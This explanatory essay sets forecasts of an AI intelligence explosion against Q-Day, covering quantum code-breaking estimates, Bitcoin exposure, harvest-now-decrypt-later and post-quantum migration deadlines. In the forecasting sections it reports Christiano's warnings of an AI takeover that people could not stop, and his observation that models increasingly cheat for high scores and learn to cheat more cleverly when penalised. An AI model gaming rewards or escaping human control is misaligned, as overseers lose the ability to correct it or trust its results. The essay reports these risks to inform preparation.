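The first proposals are for governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast progress is, and how they use AI in high-stakes decisions. Independent evaluators might examine systems before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as American nuclear inspectors do at power plants. Some of this reporting would help settle the argument about feedback, because better estimates of r require data on how companies divide their spending between people, experiments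 and AI labour.

The paper also proposes ways to slow an explosion down, including safety conditions for continued development, limits on how fast capabilities may rise, options to pause particular workloads in data centres, and methods for checking that other countries keep to an agreement. To help society adapt, it suggests emergency plans, better medical defences and AI tools that citizens can use to detect and contest unlawful government use of AI. It warns that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

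Chan and colleagues acknowledge that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so generally, which would give society more time. They also acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time, and that rivals may catch up quickly enough to preserve a balance of power. They still argue for acting, because the stakes are high and preparation takes longer than an explosion might.

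That case is reasonable for measures that would be useful even without an explosion, most clearly reporting on AI research. It is weaker for caps and pauses, which do real harm by delaying benefits and need a trigger that works. The paper acknowledges that the start of an explosion is tricky to define precisely. MacAskill and Moorhouse had suggested the moment when AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. But because the remaining work would be a bottleneck, AI could do half the work instantly while the pace of progress only doubled and then held steady. To distinguish this from an explosion, governments would have to track the pace of progress as well as the share of work that AI does.

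## What a quantum computer that breaks encryption would change

Shor's algorithm breaks only RSA, elliptic curves and closely related methods, so most other protection would survive Q-Day. Laptop disk encryption uses symmetric keys, and so does the code a bank uses to check a chip card when the shop's terminal is online. Websites that store passwords properly keep only a hash of each one, a short digital fingerprint that nobody can reverse, and Shor's algorithm doesn't help attack hashes.

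Many systems depend on the part of encryption that would fail. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) lists uses of elliptic curves alone, including web connections, encrypted messaging, passports, passwordless login, remote control of cloud servers, and updates for software and for the chips inside devices.

### Stolen secrets and forged signatures

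Someone with a quantum computer that can work out private keys could read other people's encrypted messages, including any they copied years earlier. They could also forge signatures, for example to make phones accept a false software update. Forgery becomes a threat only once the machine works, because a signature forged then can't change which updates phones accepted in the past.

A software maker signs each update with a private key, and every device holds the matching public key and installs only updates that pass the check. An attacker could use a quantum computer to calculate the private key from the public key, then sign any program as if it came from the maker. That one calculation could expose every device of that model to the attacker's software. Web browsers accept a site as genuine if one of a limited set of companies has signed for it, so an attacker with one such company's key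 could pose as any bank. Passport chips carry the signature of the state that issued them, so a forger with that state's key could make chips that pass inspection.

A signature only has to be secure when someone checks it, so firms can replace their signing keys up to the last day before Q-Day and lose very little, whereas they have to protect secrets years ahead. Some cars, satellites and industrial controllers are exceptions because the maker's public key is fixed in the hardware and no update can change it. Old documents are also a problem because, after Q-Day, someone with a quantum computer could forge a deed dated 2015. A genuine signature from 2015 would then prove little unless an archive could show that it held the document before Q-Day.

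### Harvest now, decrypt later, step by step

Suppose that a hospital sends its patients' genetic test results to a specialist clinic over a connection that uses elliptic curves.

1. The two computers each pick a secret number and send the other a public value calculated from it. Each combines its own secret number with the other's public value, and both arrive at the same session key. An eavesdropper who sees only the public values can't calculate it.
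2. The hospital's computer scrambles the records with that session key, using a symmetric cipher, and sends them.
3. A spy with access to a cable or router along the way copies both public values and the scrambled records. Neither end notices, because copying leaves the original untouched.
4. The spy stores the copy for as many years as it takes.
5. Once a quantum computer exists, the spy gives it one of the public values, and Shor's algorithm returns the secret number behind it.
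6. An ordinary computer combines that number with the other public value, gets the session key and unscrambles the records.

The quantum computer does only the fifth step, and nobody breaks the cipher itself. Switching to post-quantum cryptography after the third step would be too late to protect these records.

The harm from decrypting a secret depends on how long it stays sensitive. A payment card number expires within a few years, but genetic results matter for the patient's whole life and then to their children. A diplomatic cable that names an informant could still get that person killed decades later.

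Machine time would also limit how many recordings a spy could open. Modern web connections use a fresh key each time, so every recording requires a separate calculation. At twenty minutes each, one machine could open about 26,000 recordings a year, and at ten days each only 36. The first victims would be people and governments that the spy had singled out. Bulk transfers are more exposed, since a hospital's nightly backup may travel over a single connection with a single key. So are recordings from the years when many websites each received session keys encrypted under one long-term RSA key, because factoring a site's key would open every recorded connection that relied on it.

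Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much encrypted data spies have copied to decrypt later. In 2013 the *Guardian* published rules that allowed the US National Security Agency to keep encrypted messages for as long as it needed to break them.

### How large the machine would have to be

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking a standard 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. The estimate assumes superconducting qubits, which are tiny electrical circuits cooled close to absolute zero, in a flat grid where each one interacts only with its neighbours. It also assumes that one operation in a thousand fails, that the machine checks for errors every microsecond, and that its control electronics react within ten microseconds.

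Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in less than a million*, kept all of those assumptions and reduced the number of physical qubits to below one million, but with a running time of up to a week. He calculates the remainders in Shor's algorithm only approximately, which cuts the logical qubits from about 6,200 to about 1,400. He stores idle qubits in a denser code that uses 430 physical qubits for each logical one, compared with 1,352 for active ones. He also sets aside less space for preparing the special states that the most demanding operations use up. A single run takes 12 hours, and the attack needs about nine runs. Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without assuming better hardware.

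Elliptic-curve keys are an easier target because they are much shorter, at 256 bits. In the Google estimate, Babbush and colleagues calculate that breaking one would take at most half a million qubits and 18 to 23 minutes, under the same hardware assumptions. They kept the design secret so that nobody could use it, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way of convincing others that a claim is true without revealing the details. The proof shows that their circuit for the main step gave the right answer on 9,000 random inputs. Outsiders can therefore trust the count of logical operations, but the conversion into physical qubits still depends on the hardware behaving as assumed.

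The lowest figure comes from *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), by Cain, Xu and colleagues at the company Oratomic and the California Institute of Technology. Their qubits are single atoms held in place by lasers, which can also move any atom next to any other. This allows error-correcting codes that need far fewer atoms per logical qubit than codes on a flat grid do, with about three and a half in storage for each. However, the team assumes one round of error checking per millisecond, a thousand times slower than superconducting circuits, and a recent experiment needed several milliseconds.

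Headlines about 10,000 qubits tend to leave out the running time. By the paper's estimates, the smallest design, with 9,739 atoms, would need about two and a half years to break a single elliptic-curve key. With 11,961 atoms it would take 264 days, and with 26,000 about ten days. The ten-day design assumes that the machine can perform over a hundred of its most resource-intensive operations at once, but researchers have simulated the error rate of the technique for doing this with only about ten.

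A preprint from the French company Alice & Bob has a similar weakness. Its engineers use "cat" qubits, which strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error. ScienceAlert's *Encryption That Protects Your Bank Account Could Fall to a Quantum Computer* reports their estimate that 22,593 cat qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. The estimate requires a cat qubit to go 100 years without flipping between 0 and 1, but the company has so far managed an average of 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. If flips happened about once an hour, the machine would need some 45,000 qubits.

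| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time per key | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, 0.1% errors, a check every microsecond |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | The same |
| Babbush and colleagues | Elliptic curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | The same |
| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve | 11,961 | 264 days | Atoms, just under 0.1% errors, a check every millisecond |
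| Cain and colleagues | Elliptic curve | about 26,000 | 10 days | Atoms, with many operations at once |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days | Atoms, with many operations at once |
| Alice & Bob, as reported by ScienceAlert | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, no bit flip for 100 years |

The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA on an unchanged superconducting grid has fallen twentyfold. The 2,000-fold fall from 20 million to 10,000 in seven years compares a long RSA key on one kind of hardware with a short elliptic-curve key on another, and the attack with fewer qubits would take years instead of hours. Most of these estimates come from companies that build quantum computers and gain when the goal looks near.

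### What machines can do now

Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits made of ions (electrically charged atoms), and Google's Willow chip has 105 superconducting qubits, according to Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction*. IBM's Condor had 1,121, according to Jacobs in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. Physicists have held 6,100 atoms in a single array, but without computing on them. The largest error-corrected calculations with atoms have used up to about 500.

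The quality of the qubits matters more than the count. In October 2026 Quantinuum (2026) announced that one logical qubit on Helios had about five errors per million rounds of checking. Willow's best comparable figure was 772. Each time the engineers enlarged the code that protects the qubit, errors fell by a factor of about 12. Gidney's design needs an error rate of roughly one per million billion rounds. If errors kept falling by a factor of 12, nine more enlargements would reach that rate, and each logical qubit would need about 470 ions, up from 37 now.

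That result is for storing information, and computing with it is harder. The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) cites a *New Scientist* report that a simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000. The attack on elliptic curves takes at least 70 million demanding operations, so at that failure rate it would produce thousands of errors.

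Some announcements of "logical qubits" describe qubits whose errors can be detected but not corrected. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) examines one example, a machine that the company Infleqtion used to make 30 logical qubits out of 80 atoms. The operators can discard any run in which an error is detected, which works for a short calculation. In a calculation with millions of steps, they would have to discard almost every run.

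### Bitcoin and keys that are already public

Whoever has a bitcoin's private key can spend it, and a public ledger records every payment. Where the ledger also shows the public key, an attacker with a quantum computer could work out the private key and take the coins. Babbush and colleagues count about 6.9 million bitcoin exposed this way, roughly a third of the supply. About 1.7 million of those are at the oldest type of address, which exposes the public key, and they include rewards that early users earned for running the network.

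Later Bitcoin addresses show only a hash of the public key, which protects the coins until the owner reveals the key by spending some of them. Many owners, including several of the largest exchanges, keep using the same address afterwards because it is convenient. Taproot, a 2021 upgrade, added a type of address that shows the key itself, as the earliest addresses did.

Coins at a fresh address would still be at risk while their owner spends them. A payment waits about ten minutes on average to enter the ledger, and the public key is visible during that time. The owner of a superconducting machine could do half the calculation in advance, find the private key about nine minutes after seeing the public one, and send a rival payment with a higher fee. Payments enter the ledger at random intervals, so the chance that one is still waiting after nine minutes is e^(−9/10), or about 41%. On Dogecoin,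 which adds payments every minute, the chance is below one in 8,000. Machines built from atoms or ions would probably be too slow for this attack at first, so if only those existed, Bitcoin users could protect themselves for a while by never reusing an address.

A quantum computer would be slower than existing machines at Bitcoin mining, so some fears about Bitcoin are misplaced. Mining is a guessing contest, based on hashes, that decides who adds the next batch of payments. Even if a quantum computer could compute a hash in one microsecond, which is far beyond any realistic design, it would manage the equivalent of 0.25 trillion guesses a second, compared with 110 trillion for a popular mining machine.

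Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, has a weakness that Bitcoin lacks. One of its mechanisms depends on a public value fixed during a one-time setup. A single quantum calculation on that value would produce a backdoor that would work on ordinary computers from then on.

Owners can move their coins to safer addresses once a network adopts post-quantum signatures. Nobody can do this for coins whose owners have died or lost their keys, and exposed coins that have long sat unused may come to 2.3 million bitcoin. Users could let whoever builds a quantum computer that breaks the old signatures take these coins, or they could change the rules so that nobody can ever spend them. Changing the rules would break the promise that nobody can confiscate a bitcoin. Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments might license the coins' recovery, as with sunken treasure. A bank that pays out on a forged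 signature can often reverse the payment and compensate the customer, but Bitcoin has no one to do either.

### Will error correction scale?

The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for well over a decade that large quantum computers will never work. Error correction needs qubits that already have fairly low error rates, and Kalai holds that small noisy devices are computationally too primitive to produce them. He also expects errors to strike many qubits together, which would defeat error-correcting codes because they rely on many good qubits to correct a few bad ones.

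Larger codes have reduced errors by a steady factor on both Willow and Helios, whereas Kalai's view implies that they should stop helping early on. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who took no part in the Helios study, said in Quantinuum's press release that the findings "go a long way to retire one of the field's central technical risks". Part of Kalai's worry remains. In tests that Google's engineers published in 2024, bursts of errors across many qubits came about once an hour and limited how reliable the codes could become. An attack that takes 18 minutes might finish between two bursts, but a 12-hour run against RSA would not. Engineers will have to make the bursts much rarer, and nobody has yet shown this on a machine of thousands of qubits.

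### The poor record of quantum factoring

Quantum computers have factored only very small numbers. *Quantum Algorithm Implementations for Beginners* (2018) describes factoring 15 on a five-qubit IBM machine. The full circuit, with 12 qubits and 196 operations, was too large, so the researchers ran a simplified one with 11 operations. *Demonstration of Shor's factoring algorithm for N=21 on IBM quantum processors* (2021) reports factoring 21.

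Claims to have factored larger numbers rely on other methods or on shortcuts. *Quantum factorization of 56153 with only 4 qubits* (2014) expressed the multiplication in binary as a set of equations, then simplified them with ordinary algebra until few unknowns were left for the quantum computer. *Pretending to factor large numbers on a quantum computer* (2013) showed that if you already know the factors, you can choose the starting number for Shor's algorithm so that two qubits are enough for a number of any length.

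In a 2025 paper, the computer scientists Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus ridiculed the records for factoring numbers on quantum computers. They matched them with a home computer from 1981, an abacus and a dog that barked three times, because three is a factor of both 15 and 21. They argue that researchers pick easy numbers or build the answer into the circuit, so the records don't measure progress.

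Gutmann and Neuhaus are right about the records, but this doesn't show that a code-breaking machine is far away. Without error correction, noise ruins even an honest attempt on a small number. Once error correction works well, the step from small numbers to large ones may be short, because the work grows fairly slowly with key length. Babbush and colleagues therefore expect progress in jumps, and warn that little time may pass between breaking a 32-bit elliptic-curve key and breaking a 256-bit one. They also expect developers to become more secretive as they get close.

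If this reply is right that nobody should expect demonstrations until very late, their absence can never count against the forecast. Sceptics need another test, and the best available is the error rate of logical operations, which companies publish. If the rate stopped falling as error-correcting codes grew larger, that would be good evidence that Q-Day is a long way off.

### Turning point or repair job?

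People who remember the year-2000 bug may expect another false alarm. Many old programs stored the year as two digits, so 2000 would look the same as 1900. Firms and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day. Some people think this proves the repairs worked. Others point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less and also had few problems.

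Replacing vulnerable encryption is similar to fixing the year-2000 bug, because engineers have to find and replace an old method in millions of systems that nobody has fully listed. But the year-2000 bug had a known date and involved no attacker. A spy or thief with a quantum computer would choose the most valuable key and keep quiet about it, so a year without visible attacks after Q-Day would not show that systems were safe. Babbush and colleagues think it conceivable that the first sign of such a machine will be the movement of old coins on a blockchain. Year-2000 repairs were also in time if they were finished by 31 December 1999, whereas replacing the encryption cannot protect messages that a spy has already copied.

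For most people, Q-Day should still require only repairs that they barely notice. Post-quantum methods already protect some internet traffic, and browser and phone makers can install them in an ordinary update. These methods are new, and researchers may yet find weaknesses in them. However, the attack that Anthropic announced has no practical effect at the key sizes in use, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

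Q-Day would be a turning point for society if efforts to replace vulnerable digital signatures failed on a large scale. An attacker could then send false updates to hospitals, power companies and phones, and people would have no quick way to tell which instructions were genuine. The exposure of old secrets would be less visible and would mostly harm governments and the people they had promised to protect. Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports phasing out the vulnerable methods from then on because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

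## How uncertain the dates are, and how to prepare without one

Nobody can say when either event will happen. Forecasts for AI range from next year into the next century, and most forecasts for Q-Day fall between 2030 and the 2040s. Much of the spread in the AI dates arises because forecasters are predicting different events, so the exact event a forecast refers to matters as much as the year.

### The forecasts side by side

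Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. In public lectures in November 2026, he said AI would probably start improving much faster within a year or two as it took over AI research. He also sees a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems would be in charge and people could no longer stop them. He gives no single figure for this risk because he knows of no model or past record that could justify one.

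The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, gave mid-2028 as his median estimate in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions, has two main questions about general AI. The first is about a "weakly general" system, which must pass for human in a written conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game quickly. The second is about a system that must pass harder tests, including assembling a model car from its parts.

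The Forecasting Research Institute polls experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it defined general AI as AI that outperforms a top professional in every job that is not mainly physical. The research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers broader questions in the autumn of 2023, and Grace and colleagues (2024) published the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

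The longest-running survey on Q-Day is from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk. For its *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts, each of whom picked a range of likelihoods. For Q-Day arriving within the next ten years, the low ends of those ranges average 28% and the high ends average 49%, according to Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*.

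The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Quantum Computing* (2026) that most industry experts expect a code-breaking quantum computer, possibly as soon as the 2030s. GAO also said that experts consider the probability of one within ten years "low", as quoted in The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026). Project Eleven (2026), which sells quantum-resistant security for cryptocurrencies, has published its own model.

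| Source | Date of forecast | Exact event | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | | | |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Much faster gains in AI's abilities, as AI automates AI research | Likely within one to two years |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Median mid-2028 |
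| Clark | May 2026 | AI research with no human involvement | 60% or more by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
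| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
| **Q-Day** | | | |
| Mosca and Piani | March 2026 | A quantum computer breaks a 2,048-bit RSA key within a day | 28–49% within ten years |
| Project Eleven | May 2026 | A quantum computer can break the encryption in use | 2033, with scenarios for 2030 and 2042 |
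| GAO | October 2026, from an audit that ended in September 2025 | A quantum computer can break vulnerable public-key encryption | "Low" probability within ten years, possibly as soon as the 2030s |

### Which dates have moved

Estimates of Q-Day have moved earlier. The previous survey, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), reported lower and higher average probabilities of 19% and 34% that Q-Day would come within ten years. The higher average had been 31% the year before and has since risen to 49%. Some of the latest rise is automatic, because the ten-year window now ends later. An expert who has always expected Q-Day in 2035 would have put it outside the window in 2024 and would put it inside now. In the 2024 survey, the higher average rose from 14% for five years to 34% for ten, or about four points for each extra year, so the 15 months between the reports would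 account for about five points of the 15-point rise. A change in who answered may explain some of the remainder, but the experts do seem to have become more worried.

GAO's "low" probably reflects an older version of this survey rather than a disagreement with it. GAO's chart of expert opinion covers 32 experts as of December 2024, when Mosca and Piani published their previous report. GAO did its audit between February 2024 and September 2025, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*, and then spent a year preparing the public version. The audit ended before Google's researchers and others cut their estimates of the machine's size in 2026.

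Forecast dates for AI have moved both earlier and later. AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers put the date when machines do every task better than people at 2060, and its 2023 survey put it at 2047. In 2020 Metaculus forecasters thought general AI was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 they expected it in about 2031, and they have since moved the date later, to October 2032.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in 2027. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding was late 2029. In April 2026 he brought it forward to mid-2028, partly because he now thought AI's abilities were doubling faster. He had good reasons each time, but a government can't rely on a forecast that shifts by more than a year in a few months to know whether it has two years or four.

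### Why the forecasts disagree

None of the questions about general AI is about an intelligence explosion. AI could automate the work of AI companies long before a robot could assemble a model car, because AI research happens on computers. A system could also pass all four of the weaker Metaculus tests and still be useless as a researcher. The forecasts by Christiano, Clark and Kokotajlo are closer to what the theory describes, and they are among the earliest in the table. All three belong to the small group who have thought hardest about the feedback, so their agreement could reflect shared assumptions as easily as better information.

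Experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better than people, and when they would be able to do every occupation better. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but the answers were 2047 and 2116. The researchers gave answers 69 years apart to nearly the same question, so they do not have a firm forecast in mind.

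The estimated date of Q-Day also depends on which encryption has to be broken. The experts in Mosca and Piani's survey estimated when a quantum computer could break RSA, but a smaller machine could break an elliptic-curve key. For this reason, David Shaw, chief analyst at a quantum consultancy, calls the usual focus on RSA "materially misguided". Most web connections rely on elliptic-curve keys, so their encryption could fail well before RSA does.

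Many of the dates are also conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is conditional on general AI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The panel's implied chance of general AI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%), and the date at which the chance reaches 50% must be later. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that no major disaster interrupts science. Christiano's best-known figure, that a takeover would be "something like a coin flip", applies if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will not, though he still thinks the risk is exceptionally high.

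Some forecasters extend a trend and others rely on judgement. METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose this length was 16 hours in March 2026. If it doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo now assumes, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2028. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025, it will get there in spring 2030. Even then, completing year-long tasks half the time may not be enough to automate research.

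Expert judgement avoids that false precision, but it has tended to lag behind events. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But high test scores have often led to only modest changes in how people work, so the experts may be right to discount the scores.

Tests also run out of hard questions. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its current test set has too few long tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Forecasters who rely on this trend have lost their best measure just as the tasks become long enough to matter for research. Q-Day forecasters are better off because engineers can keep measuring the error rate of logical qubits, which still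 has a long way to fall.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, one of the survey's two authors, proposed a rule for deciding when to replace encryption without knowing the date of Q-Day. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years an organisation needs to replace its encryption, and z the number of years until Q-Day. Data is at risk if

x + y > z

The organisation keeps using the old encryption until year y, and the last record it encrypts that way must stay secret for another x years. If Q-Day comes before year x + y, a spy who copied that record can read it while it still needs to be secret.

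Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration to new encryption methods takes 8 years, and Q-Day is 12 years away. Because 10 plus 8 is more than 12, some records are at risk, namely those encrypted between years 2 and 8. Earlier records stop being sensitive before Q-Day, and later ones use the new methods. If Q-Day is only 5 years away, every record encrypted in the next 8 years is at risk.

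| When the hospital encrypts a record | It must stay secret until | Years a spy can read it too early, Q-Day in year 12 | Years a spy can read it too early, Q-Day in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | year 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Year 2 | year 12 | 0 | 7 |
| Year 5 | year 15 | 3 | 10 |
| Just before year 8 | year 18 | 6 | 10 |

If Q-Day comes at the earlier date, five years from now, no migration could prevent some of the harm. Records stay sensitive for 10 years, so those from the past five years would still be sensitive on Q-Day, and a spy may already have them. A hospital couldn't protect those records even if it changed its encryption overnight. It should still hurry, because every year it cuts from the migration protects another year of records. If it took the full 8 years, it would run on broken encryption for the last three, when an attacker could also forge signatures.

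Nobody can say when Q-Day will come, but the rule just requires judging whether it could come within x + y years, which is 18 years for this hospital. Mosca and Piani's experts put the chance of it coming within ten years at 28–49%, so the chance within 18 must be higher. The hospital only has to decide whether to accept that risk.

Mosca heads a company that specialises in post-quantum security, so he has an interest in the answer, but this does not affect the arithmetic. The rule's main weakness is that it assumes someone is copying the data. Most organisations' records are probably not worth storing for ten years and then decrypting with scarce quantum computer time. For signatures, x is usually zero, so the rule only requires finishing the migration before Q-Day.

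### What is due in 2030, 2031 and 2035

The American deadlines come from different documents, though news reports often run them together. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), in June 2026. It requires civilian agencies' most important systems to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by 31 December 2030 and for signatures by 31 December 2031. These are the systems on the government's list of high-value assets and those where a breach would do severe harm. The order excludes national security systems and sets no deadline in 2035.

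The memo that carries out the order, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), gives agencies until 2035 to migrate their remaining systems, taking into account risk and which products are on sale. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, also applies the 2030 and 2031 dates to other systems that hold highly sensitive data. *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (Help Net Security, 2026) traces the 2035 target to National Security Memorandum 10, which President Biden signed in 2022.

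The order applies to businesses only if they sell to the government. It gave regulators 180 days to propose a rule that would require certain contractors to meet the new standards by the end of 2030. National Law Review points out that this deadline would cover signatures, so contractors would have to replace theirs a year before the agencies they work for do.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) decides which encryption methods agencies may use. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists RSA and elliptic curves as "deprecated" after 2030 and "disallowed" after 2035. Agencies may still use a deprecated method if they accept the risk. NIST's 2024 draft would have deprecated only the shorter keys after 2030, but the final version covers every approved size (Ivezic, 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*), which makes sense because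 longer keys do little to stop Shor's algorithm.

Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* compares these dates with other official schedules, including the US National Security Agency's CNSA 2.0 rules for national security systems.

| Text or body | Who it covers | By 2030 | By 2031 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14412 | Civilian agencies' most important systems | New methods for keys | New methods for signatures | No date |
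| Budget office memo | Civilian agencies | The same, plus other highly sensitive systems | The same, plus other highly sensitive systems | Remaining systems |
| NIST IR 8547 | Users of NIST standards | Old methods deprecated after this year | – | Old methods disallowed after this year |
| CNSA 2.0 | US national security systems | Only new methods for signing software | – | Complete |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | UK organisations | Planning finished by 2028 | Highest-priority systems | Everything |
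| European Union | Member states | High-risk uses | – | Medium-risk uses |

Google has set an earlier deadline of 2029 for finishing its own migration. National Law Review gives that year as the earliest Google thinks Q-Day could arrive. A company can reasonably choose an early deadline without expecting Q-Day by then, so the date is better evidence of Google's caution than of its forecast.

By Mosca's rule, the official deadlines still leave data at risk. Suppose Q-Day comes at the start of 2033, in line with Project Eleven's baseline. If an agency switches its keys on the last permitted day in 2030, its data from 2023 to 2030 that must stay secret for ten years would be at risk. A lower-priority system that switched at the end of 2035 would spend three years on broken encryption.

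### How far the migration has got

The easiest part, updating browsers and web servers, is well under way. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, reported in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* that post-quantum key agreement protected more than half of the human web traffic it handled. Post-quantum signatures are far behind because websites, browsers and the companies that certify websites must all change together.

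Older and more specialised systems are harder to prepare. GAO found that none of the 24 major agencies had fully prepared. According to MeriTalk's *GAO*, only one had a complete inventory of its priority systems with vulnerable encryption, 18 reported a lack of expertise, and none had tested the new methods in its own systems. Officials at 15 agencies said it was too early to use automated tools to find vulnerable systems, or that they were waiting for advice on which tools to use. One department's unclassified systems alone support more than four million devices.

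These findings predate the June 2026 order, which may have changed the situation. Vought's memo gave agencies 120 days, until late October, to submit migration plans. But a plan depends on an inventory, and almost no agency had a complete one a year earlier. The government estimates that migrating its priority systems will cost about $7.1 billion, much of it to replace old equipment that cannot run the new encryption. GAO found that agencies' own cost figures were unreliable.

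Earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to its full use, according to NIST in MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. At that pace, the standards published in August 2024 would be in full use between 2034 and 2044. Meeting the 2035 target would therefore require a pace close to the fastest of those changes, and meeting the 2030 deadline would require a much faster one, though for fewer systems.

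Cryptocurrencies have no government to set a deadline for switching to post-quantum cryptography. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) surveys the twenty largest and finds that none has fully switched. It concludes that a timely migration would finish before a quantum computer could break their current cryptography, even if such a machine arrived in 2035, so the obstacle is getting users to agree on the change.

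Organisations run some risk of migrating to a method that later fails. Anthropic's theoretical attack is no threat at the key sizes in use. According to MeriTalk, both the cryptographers who reviewed it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to keep migrating and to build systems that can switch methods quickly. Vought's memo also allows a hybrid that combines an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid is more complicated to run, but it protects against a flaw in the new method until Q-Day, when the old method stops working.

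### Is there a Mosca's rule for an intelligence explosion?

Part of the rule carries over. If a safeguard takes y years to put in place and the danger is z years away, work must start now whenever y is greater than z. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the first duties applied nearly four years later, in February 2025. If Christiano is right that progress will speed up within a year or two, a law that took that long would be too late even if someone proposed it tomorrow.

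The rest of the comparison is weaker. A hospital can estimate y because the replacement exists and engineers have to install it. Nobody can estimate how long it will take to make highly capable AI safe, because that requires research whose results are unknown. Christiano says that training now produces models that increasingly cheat to get high scores, that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

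z also depends on choices. A hospital cannot delay Q-Day, but AI companies and governments could slow an intelligence explosion by doing less of the research that leads to it. Christiano therefore argues that AI development should probably slow down now, to gain time to build the security and governance needed to slow it more later. If he is wrong about the date, delaying AI's benefits could be a much greater loss than replacing encryption a few years early, so a forecast that justifies post-quantum migration may not justify slowing AI.

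An intelligence explosion has no close counterpart to x, the years for which old data stays sensitive. Recorded messages become readable on Q-Day whatever anyone does later, whereas most of today's AI systems will be obsolete before an explosion. The nearest match is an irreversible choice, such as publishing a powerful model for anyone to download.

### Acting on warning signs

Governments can also prepare by agreeing in advance what they will do if a measurement passes a set threshold. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (Meckel, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) starts from the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows early on what a technology will do, and by the time they know, it is too entrenched to change. The paper proposes a "Quantum Risk Simulator" that would keep updating the probabilities of harm as new results come in. The simulator is only a concept, and the case for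 it relies on a loose analogy between quantum randomness and uncertainty about policy. But continual updating is a sound idea, and it suits AI as well.

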